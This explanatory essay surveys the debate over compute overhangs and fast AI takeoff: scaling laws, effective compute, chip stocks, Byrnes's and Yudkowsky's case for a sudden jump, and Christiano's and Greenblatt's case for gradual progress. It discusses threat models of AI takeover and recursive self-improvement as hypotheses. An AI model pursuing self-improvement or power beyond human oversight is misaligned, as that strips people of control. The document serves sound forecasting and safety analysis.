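# Sudden capability jumps when a more efficient AI architecture meets existing compute

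## Compute, algorithms and what an overhang is

A compute overhang is a stock of AI chips much larger than a newly found learning method needs to reach a given capability. Companies have filled data centres with chips to train and run current AI. If researchers found a far better method, its developers would not have to wait for new hardware. AI might then leap ahead within weeks or months, or it might still improve in steps that outsiders could follow.

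Current AI systems such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers start with random parameters and feed the network examples, which for a language model means enormous amounts of text. After each batch, a program adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the examples a little better. The network's final ability depends on how much arithmetic this process uses, called compute, and on how efficiently the method turns that arithmetic into ability.

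### Training compute and architecture

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Engineers measure chip speed, a different quantity, in FLOP per second.

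A neural network's architecture is how its parts connect and what each part computes. Almost all large language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer compares each word of a text with every word before it, so 1,000 words involve about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 words about 50 million. Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so 10,000 words take 10,000 steps. This requires less arithmetic, but each step has to wait for the previous one. A transformer can make its comparisons at the same time during training, which suits chips with thousands of parallel circuits. An architecture therefore affects both the amount of arithmetic and how fast hardware can do it.

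A paradigm is broader than an architecture. It is a whole way of building AI, including the architecture, the learning method and the source of the training signal. A program that learns by predicting text and one that learns by acting in a simulated world belong to different paradigms, even if both contain a transformer.

### How to compare an old method with a new one

Within a single method, error falls with compute in a surprisingly regular way. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs, and it gives a model's error as a function of compute, model size or data. One common form is:

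L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, C is the training compute and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable error (L − E) by about 11%, for example from 1.00 at 10^24 FLOP to 0.89 at 10^25 and 0.79 at 10^26. Engineers get such smooth curves only if they have a good scaling recipe, a set of tested rules for setting model size, data, learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and other choices as compute grows.

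The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. If a transformer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach the same error that a new architecture reaches with 10^24, the gain is 10. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a real case of about that size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, rated V3 as equal to or better than Meta's Llama 3 405B, though DeepSeek had used only about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

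The gain can be scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute. If two methods have the same α, their curves are parallel, and a gain of 10 in a small experiment is still a gain of 10 in a very large run. But if the new method has an α of 0.06 and the old method has an α of 0.05, the gain grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the new method's α is lower than the old method's, the gain shrinks as compute increases. This matters a great deal for the argument about overhangs because researchers nearly always test new ideas on small models first.

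Effective compute measures hardware and methods on one scale. It is the actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method, so a run of 10^26 FLOP with a gain of 10 counts as 10^27. Speedups outside AI can also be split into hardware and algorithmic gains. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

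Training compute for the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The compute needed for a given result in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, has fallen about threefold a year. Epoch AI calls this second estimate highly uncertain, and it leaves out refinements made after pre-training. Together, these trends increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year.

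These rates give some sense of how large a gain would count as a discontinuity, which forecasters define as a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A sudden 1,000-fold gain would equal a little over six years of algorithmic progress, but only about two and a half years of growth in effective compute. Whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on which rate one uses, and people who argue about sudden jumps do not always specify. The measure fails if the new method can learn something that the old one cannot learn at any scale, because no amount of compute would let the old method match it.

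### How much compute exists

A frontier run is one of the largest training runs of its time. The largest on public record trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have almost certainly taken place since, but AI companies rarely publish the figures. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, though this is only an extrapolation.

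The stock of chips is easier to count, because chipmakers report their sales. The usual unit is the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the chip's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers as the standard. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that, as a rough rule, halving the precision of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. An H100 therefore performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers.

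By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, about three times the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of those were running, if installation takes three months. Sales through late 2026 have to be projected from growth rates. A November headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips* says computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Either rate gives a little over 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026.

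What can such chips do? Take a cluster of 100,000, a size that the leading systems had already passed by the time of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so engineers multiply the rated speed by a utilisation, here 40%. A month has about 2.6 million seconds:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

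At that pace, the cluster would take five months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. If the 50 million H100-equivalents of late 2026 could all work together, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a month, enough for a hundred such runs.

These chips cannot all work together because they sit in many places under many owners, and most of them are busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, ranging from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to about 600,000 at SpaceXAI (the former xAI). The five estimates total about 6 million, well under half of the chips then running. OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users.

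Still, a single company's share of compute is large compared with past training runs. The half that OpenAI kept for research and training could deliver about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, nearly twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The biggest individual sites are also growing faster than the world total. According to Epoch AI's records, the capacity of the largest data centre rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 the following June, and the record has doubled about every seven months. So a developer with a much better method would have enough chips of its own to use it, though it would need to interrupt some of its other work.

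### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The idea predates this hardware. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the then-common argument that computers would soon match the brain's processing power and that human-level AI would follow soon after. They asked what would happen if software turned out to be the harder part. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while researchers searched for the right program, so there would be plenty of machines to run the first program that reached human level.

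Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this situation a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They pointed out that AIs could copy themselves across existing machines until they outnumbered people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" and gave it as one reason a takeoff might be fast. A takeoff is the passage from AI of modest capability to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom also thought that if a single missing insight had held the field back, AI might jump from below human level to far above it.

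The early texts on overhang were mainly about running a finished AI. With modern neural networks, training takes far more compute than running one copy of the finished model. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for months, while a single copy needs only a few. As a result, people now use "overhang" for different situations that the early texts did not distinguish.

In one use of the term, an overhang exists when chips already running an older algorithm could do much more with a better one.

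"Overhang" can also mean the surplus of compute that appears when training ends, when the algorithm already exists and the same chips can run many copies of the model. Suppose that a cluster of 24,000 H100s has trained a model of 70 billion parameters, that each chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second, and that each copy needs 40 tokens a second to work at a useful pace. The cluster can then run 1.2 million copies at once. For today's large models, the number of copies depends more on memory than on arithmetic, because each copy has to store its own record of its current task. Jason Li of Epoch AI takes this into account and estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could support about 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

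People also speak of an overhang when chips pile up during a pause in training, ready for use when the pause ends.

The dispute over sudden jumps from a better architecture is about chips that already exist when a more efficient algorithm is found, and "compute overhang" refers to this situation from here on. Copies still matter to the dispute because whoever trained the new system could also run it in large numbers at once, but they would come after the jump and would not cause it.

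### What it means to skip warning stages

A hypothetical case shows why an overhang could shorten the time people have to react. Suppose reaching some dangerous capability with transformers would take 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI's entire late-2025 fleet would need more than four years to supply that. If a small team then finds a method that needs 10,000 times less compute, the requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP, which the cluster of 100,000 chips can supply in three days.

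The team would probably have made its discovery on a much smaller run, such as one of 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can finish in under four days. The results might not impress anyone. The dangerous run would use 10,000 times as much compute. On the big cluster, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about four minutes, one of 10^23 about forty minutes, and one of 10^24 about seven hours. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it has in recent frontier runs, a 10,000-fold increase would take between five and six years.

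The growth of language models illustrates what can happen over such a period. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training Grok 4 five years later took roughly 1,600 times as much. In between, hundreds of millions of people tried models of intermediate strength, researchers learned how those models failed and how people misused them, and governments began to write AI laws.

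AI skips warning stages when it goes from unimpressive to dangerous with no widely noticed weaker version in between. Weaker versions may still exist. In the made-up case there are several, but each exists for a few hours inside one company, so outsiders cannot study it or even hear of it. A weaker version that the developers publish but hardly anyone takes seriously would not count as a warning either.

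The three-day figure is a lower limit. It includes only the time for the final run's arithmetic, and it holds only if the 10,000-fold gain persists from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and the team's scaling recipe works on the first attempt.

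## The case for a sudden jump

The argument for a sudden jump has four premises and a conclusion. Many people accept some of the premises and reject others, and the evidence for and against each one is different.

1. A learning algorithm exists that is far more efficient than those in use today. The main evidence is the human brain, along with experiments that compare architectures at several scales.
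2. Once this algorithm has produced its first impressive result, little work separates it from superhuman ability. The histories of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games, and of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, bear on this. So does the amount of research that AI systems can now do themselves.
3. Existing chips can run the algorithm. This depends on how much computing the brain really does, and on whether an advantage found in small experiments survives in large ones.
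4. Those chips are already there in bulk. Sales figures settle most of this, but a training run may also need data, experienced engineers and other things that nobody has stockpiled.
5. So the jump is fast. The closest historical test is the time that earlier architectures took to get from a first paper to the largest training runs.

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of the case. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superhuman AI. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about how future AI might work. He expects that large language models will never become superhuman, but estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance picture a smooth path from these models to superhuman AI.

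Byrnes's test of general intelligence is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People do such things, so some algorithm can do them. Byrnes believes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for this, however much developers add to them, and that a different paradigm will succeed. He does not argue for this in the post. If he is wrong, a better paradigm could still appear, but language models might reach superhuman ability first.

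### Why nobody might have found it yet

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't discovered yet. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and people used the same brain design to survive on the savannah and later to invent farming, computers and rockets.

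An obvious objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI methods and would have found this one by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a reshaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few people were working full-time on suitcases, so the comparison with AI is loose. His example from statistics may be a closer parallel, since confusion about cause and effect lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

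Byrnes also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a problem can go unsolved for that long and still have a simple solution, because many proofs that look elegant afterwards were very hard to find. A simple core of intelligence could likewise go undiscovered for a long time.

### How little compute it might need

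Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics chip to run, and he thinks the same chip would be enough to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in that year, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. He bases the guess on his view of what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

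In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, and he thinks training up to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent. At 40% utilisation, ten H100s deliver about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two weeks. A run using the full 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take the same GPUs about two months.

Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a training run. The world's stock of chips would then matter mainly after training, when the developers (or the AI itself) wanted more copies. He expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If one gaming chip can run one copy, the about 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 could run at least that many.

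*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes the more general claim that some architectures probably improve much faster with compute than transformers do. Such an architecture might become superhuman on far less compute than today's best models use and still need a data centre, so the first premise does not depend on so small a machine.

### From the first impressive result to superhuman ability

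In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that getting the new paradigm from its first impressive results to superhuman ability would take 0 to 30 person-years of research (a person-year is one researcher working for a year). By superhuman he means much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

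He starts counting when the new paradigm does something that looks like a step towards general intelligence, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. The count leaves out all the earlier work, which he expects to be hard. Language models can already do so much that a new method would attract little money or attention until it could do things they cannot.

Language models have improved a lot since Byrnes wrote this in June 2025, so a new kind of system now has to do more to impress people. This makes the short distance he describes between impressive and superhuman AI more plausible, because a system that outperforms today's models is closer to superhuman. But it also makes the jump smaller, at least measured from the best AI people use now.

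He expects a short distance mainly because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. This makes them useful early, since the text already contains human knowledge, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. People do not learn this way. Someone who hears a baffling remark will usually ask what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to produce the same words in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not.

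Byrnes expects the next paradigm to work things out for itself instead of copying human answers. It would have to reach human-level understanding on its own, so anything that could keep it from becoming superhuman would probably also keep it from being useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games entirely by playing against itself. He argues that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond any human.

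### What would limit the rate?

Byrnes lists several ways to improve on a single human brain once the basic algorithm works. Developers could add neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious about ideas, or create copies that pool what they have learned. He then considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI progress will be gradual. The objection is that developers could use speed, size and copying before AI reached human level, to make up for its other weaknesses, so these advantages would not all arrive at once.

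Byrnes replies that progress can be slow only if something that takes a long time to fix is holding it back. That obstacle would have to let the new paradigm do impressive things yet keep it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one that would. If developers did get stuck, he adds, they could turn to about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would quickly become useful once people understood the basic design.

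One commenter on Byrnes's post gave another reason why success might come late and suddenly. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that each worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position, even if the brain evolved gradually.

Still, failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists. Critics have suggested some, including that the first version might be inefficient and improve only slowly.

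Byrnes later looked for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself brought less than a tenfold gain in efficiency between 2018 and early 2026, or around 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, including the right balance between model size and data. His figure is much lower than Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain in pre-training efficiency, which seems to imply a long series of improvements after the first discovery. Byrnes attributes up to threefold of the gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and less than 1.5-fold to five other well-known refinements combined. He allows another twofold for everything else.

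In this account, much of the remaining progress came from better training data, methods for handling longer texts and optimising programs for particular chips. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop. He suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, a better learning algorithm 5, better-optimised programs 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600.

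If Byrnes is right, researchers got close to the transformer's best efficiency soon after they found it, and might do the same with the next paradigm. He warns that he wrote the analysis quickly, has no experience training language models and considers such analogies weak evidence. Even by his count, language models also needed years of work on data and chips. He expects the next paradigm to avoid most of that work because it will not depend on training data and will need very little compute. The history therefore supports his view only if both expectations are correct.

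### Why the jump needs no self-improvement

Thirty person-years of work would take a team of 15 two years. This agrees with Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years between the stage when the new paradigm seems irrelevant to general intelligence and the arrival of superhuman AI. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within a week. Developers could choose to go more slowly if they kept the algorithm secret and were far ahead of everyone else, but Byrnes thinks this would add months at best.

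Most earlier accounts of a fast takeoff relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Byrnes explains why he does not need it with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Some people who expect language models to become superhuman within months think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems will do the research themselves and raise optimization power faster than recalcitrance rises. Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff relies only on low recalcitrance. In the formula, making the AI 1,000 times easier to improve has the same effect as expanding a team of 15 researchers to 15,000.

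He accepts that the new AI could then speed up its own development. But he thinks any AI that excelled at AI research would have a general competence that carried over to every other field. By then it would already have passed the dangerous threshold, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already brief period.

Byrnes also doubts that anyone would deploy the new AI widely before it became superhuman. A project that needs ten chips has no urgent need for revenue. Its engineers would achieve more by improving the model than by preparing it for customers, and people would want time to study it first. Superhuman AI might therefore arrive in a world much like today's, with more chips and better language models. He puts its arrival at "probably 5 to 25 years" away, with little confidence in either number.

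### Yudkowsky's argument from thresholds

Byrnes is developing a much older position, associated mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky set it out in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), in reply to Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world.

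Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, yet they have less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Evolution changes only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have produced an enormous range of new abilities.

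Yudkowsky's example from physics is the nuclear reactor. Each fission releases neutrons, which can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor is the ratio between one generation of neutrons and the one before. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has about 45 with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001. A 0.2% difference in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Yudkowsky applied this comparison specifically to self-improvement, which he relied on more heavily than Byrnes does. He thought that an AI mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it.

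Once a design works, a developer can scale it up with more compute. Yudkowsky imagined a developer who combines perception, memory and other abilities that chimpanzees have, then adds reflection and gets something like a human mind. Unlike a biological brain, this mind could suddenly become 100 times larger if given 100 times as many chips, and some of its thoughts could run 10,000 times faster. The weaker precursors would not have received those chips, because a company's board would spend $100 million on scaling up only after an exciting result. The new system might also start out with strengths that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

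Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for general usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so they would pick up useful general abilities as early as they could. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI *might* develop more smoothly than human intelligence did. That seems fair, but his own example, a single threshold in the evolution of brains, likewise shows only that thresholds are possible. It doesn't show how likely the next AI algorithm is to cross one. Yudkowsky has also been vague about how many discoveries remain, guessing in a TED talk that superintelligence was "zero to two" breakthroughs of the transformer's size away.

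### A version that needs no tiny computer

A weaker version of the argument requires neither a gaming chip nor a threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander makes it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), in reply to people who think AI cannot become dangerous soon because it still needs a new paradigm. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer in 2017 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander says that most of this time was spent scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

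At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could do the arithmetic of GPT-3's training in about two hours and that of GPT-4's in about six days. A new method that needed 10^26 FLOP, 5,000 times Byrnes's figure, would take about a month. So the third and fourth premises can hold even if the new method needs a lot of compute.

However, scaling up takes more than chips. Developers also had to learn how to train large transformers, and a new paradigm might need its own methods for scaling. Alexander makes a strong argument about the time needed to build data centres, but a weaker one about the time needed to learn how to use them.

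Alexander himself does not conclude that there will be a jump. He thinks leading companies will avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, and then expects progress to resume from the same point at the same rate. His argument leads to a sudden jump only if the new method is both much more efficient and quick to scale.

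On when the next paradigm might come, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the latest paradigm is *a* years old, the chance that the next one arrives within *t* years is:

t / (a + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the rule gives a 25% chance of one within a little over five years. Because the rule uses no information about AI except one date, it supports little more than not assuming that a new paradigm is decades away.

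### How many years of progress would arrive at once

An efficiency gain can be converted into years if one knows how fast effective compute normally grows. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, provides a rate in a comment on Byrnes's post. He equates two years of overall AI progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. For a sudden gain of G, the number of years is then:

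years = 2 × log(G) / log(400)

For a 1,000-fold gain, this gives 2 × 3 / 2.6, or about 2.3 years. Greenblatt uses a slightly slower rate, 15-fold a year, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which would give about 2.6 years. The same gain equals more years of progress if only progress in algorithms is counted.

| Sudden efficiency gain | Years of overall AI progress (400-fold per two years) | Years of algorithmic progress (threefold per year) |
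|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| 250,000-fold | 4.1 | 11.3 |

Past models give some idea of what a 1,000-fold gain would mean. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt estimated that someone who trained a model today with only GPT-3's compute would get one somewhat better than GPT-4. About six and a half years of better algorithms and data therefore improved models by roughly as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If efficiency triples each year, it rises about 1,250-fold in that time. A sudden 1,000-fold gain would therefore be about as large a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, made on the same chips and starting from the best models of the day.

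Greenblatt has also tried to relate effective compute to human skill. For AI that already matches top experts, he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, run each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise skill by 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. A 1,000-fold increase would then give 27 times as many copies, about twice the speed, and 3.6 standard deviations of skill. In a profession of two million people, 3.6 standard deviations is the gap between the median member and roughly the 300th best. He considers the skill figure very uncertain, and based it partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

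The last row of the table is a minimum for Byrnes's scenario. He expects human-level AI from 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest training runs of late 2026 probably use around 5 × 10^27, which is 250,000 times as much. If those runs still fall short of human level by his definition, the gain must be larger than 250,000, and the jump must equal more than four years of overall progress. If language models could never reach that level with any amount of compute, as Byrnes believes, the gain is infinite and cannot be converted into years of progress.

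## The case for a gradual arrival

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before anyone builds a superintelligence. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. In a fast takeoff, the economy could look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence arrived.

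Christiano expects a gradual arrival for two main reasons. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. And an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have almost as much impact. Christiano thinks most of the history of technology fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

### Why investors would close the gap

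The argument also relies on investors seeking profit. Suppose a company could raise $1 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that someone could almost certainly have raised $500 million six months earlier for an AI that would "merely radically transform the world", and made huge profits in the meantime. If investors fund each step as soon as it is profitable, no single step can be very large.

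In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken off first. He also suggested measuring progress by the compute a task requires, because people can do almost any task with a lot of compute before they can do it with less. A new ability should therefore appear first in a system that uses a lot of compute.

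Christiano allows for jumps in neglected fields. He thinks this happened in Go, where DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. A single AI project can also improve suddenly when its engineers learn a trick they had missed, but the leading projects have already used the easy tricks. He expected AI to attract so much money, perhaps trillions of dollars, that no huge improvement would remain both easy to find and undiscovered.

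It is unclear whether this reasoning covers a new architecture. AI is a crowded field, but most of the money goes into language models. The AI researcher François Chollet says that language models have "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and that OpenAI set back progress towards human-level AI by perhaps five to ten years. If he is right, the search for alternatives is a small field within a large one, and by Christiano's reasoning small fields can see sudden jumps. The Wright brothers' success is also hard to classify, because few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships.

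The investment argument also weakens as training gets cheaper. If a run costs $1 billion, a company with $500 million can train a weaker AI first. But if Byrnes is right that ten H100s are enough, almost any research group could already afford the full run. Researchers would lack only the idea, and investors could not get that idea sooner by paying for a smaller run.

### Whether weaker versions would matter

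Yudkowsky supported his doubts about weaker versions with examples from evolution and technology. He said that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also expected regulation to hold back weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years, and a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car years before it was allowed to sell one.

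Christiano answered that if powerful prototypes can come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent such products, so the two struggled to find anything to bet on before the very end. Christiano objected that people who make few predictions in advance should not claim credit when AI surprises everyone.

Greenblatt thinks events since then favour Christiano a little. People who expected gradual progress predicted massive investment in AI before superintelligence, and the investment came. Those who expected a sudden takeoff made almost no prediction about investment, and Yudkowsky had expected little economic effect. Greenblatt thinks this evidence favours gradual progress by about two to one. Someone who had put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 90% should lower it to about 82%, and someone at 50% should lower it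 to 33%.

Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Christiano wrote his essay before language models became important. In comments on Byrnes's post about the "simple(ish) core" of intelligence, Greenblatt argued that much of the essay would also apply to whatever replaces language models.

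Greenblatt argues that the new paradigm will work badly at first, because someone will build a version that lacks the most efficient parts of the algorithm before anyone has a complete one. He expects this even if the algorithm has a simple core. A 30-page guide could explain the core of language models, yet it took many years of research to reach today's models. He also thinks the brain's learning algorithm is much more complex than a language model's, and that an AI only as complex as a language model would perform far worse than the brain.

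Byrnes replied that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. He also asked what the progress in language-model algorithms had consisted of. Greenblatt said that companies keep much of this secret, and that outsiders have a poor understanding of how much algorithms have improved since GPT-3.

Byrnes later answered with the estimate described earlier, that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he loosely associates Christiano with the idea that researchers quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Byrnes uses this idea to support a sudden takeoff, although Christiano is the best-known critic of that scenario.

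However, some of Byrnes's other figures support Greenblatt's argument. Byrnes guesses that better programming for a given set of chips can make a careless early version about 20 times faster, and that a further threefold gain may still be possible even many months later. If the next paradigm resembled language models, the factor of 20 would multiply with a tenfold gain from improving the algorithm, so the first version would be up to 200 times less efficient than a mature one.

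Byrnes and Greenblatt would still disagree about when researchers do this work. Byrnes expects them to do most of it while the paradigm still looks unimportant, because nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. Greenblatt expects people to already be using the inefficient version while researchers improve it.

### Mixing the old and new paradigms

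Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of the new paradigm with language models. A method that achieves little by itself might still improve an existing model. AI progress might then speed up, but it would start from a level people already knew.

Developers could also train the new algorithm on human text, even if the brain does not learn that way. Greenblatt suggests using roughly 10^26 FLOP to imitate the best human data. This should make the AI useful earlier, and therefore at a lower level of ability, than if it had to work everything out for itself.

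Byrnes doubts that this would help. He imagines adding a module to a woman's brain that makes her automatically repeat what she has heard other people say in the same situation. He thinks the module would get in the way of her learning. She can benefit from predicting what others would say without having to say it herself. He expects an AI that relied partly on imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

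Greenblatt answers that language models learn more from text than how to repeat it. Training on random collections of code, for example, makes them better at many other tasks. He does not mind if Byrnes calls this prediction instead of imitation. As long as human data helps, AI should move more smoothly through the range of human ability.

Byrnes is also sceptical about adding parts of the brain's design to language models. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that AI developers already know about the other useful parts, such as learning from rewards and negative feedback loops. He says a mixture that is no better than a language model wouldn't count against him, because he claims only that little work lies between the first results that language models cannot match and superintelligence. This is a fair defence of what he wrote, but it does not address the case Greenblatt has in mind,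 in which a mixture beats language models and still falls well short of superintelligence.

### Big clusters before small ones

Greenblatt's most important objection is that developers will probably reach each new ability on a huge cluster first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

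Greenblatt gives the example of an algorithm that is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. It would need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would be better than people at some specific tasks. He thinks getting from there to the brain's efficiency would take a while. This is his answer to Byrnes, who could not think of an obstacle that would allow impressive results but delay superintelligence.

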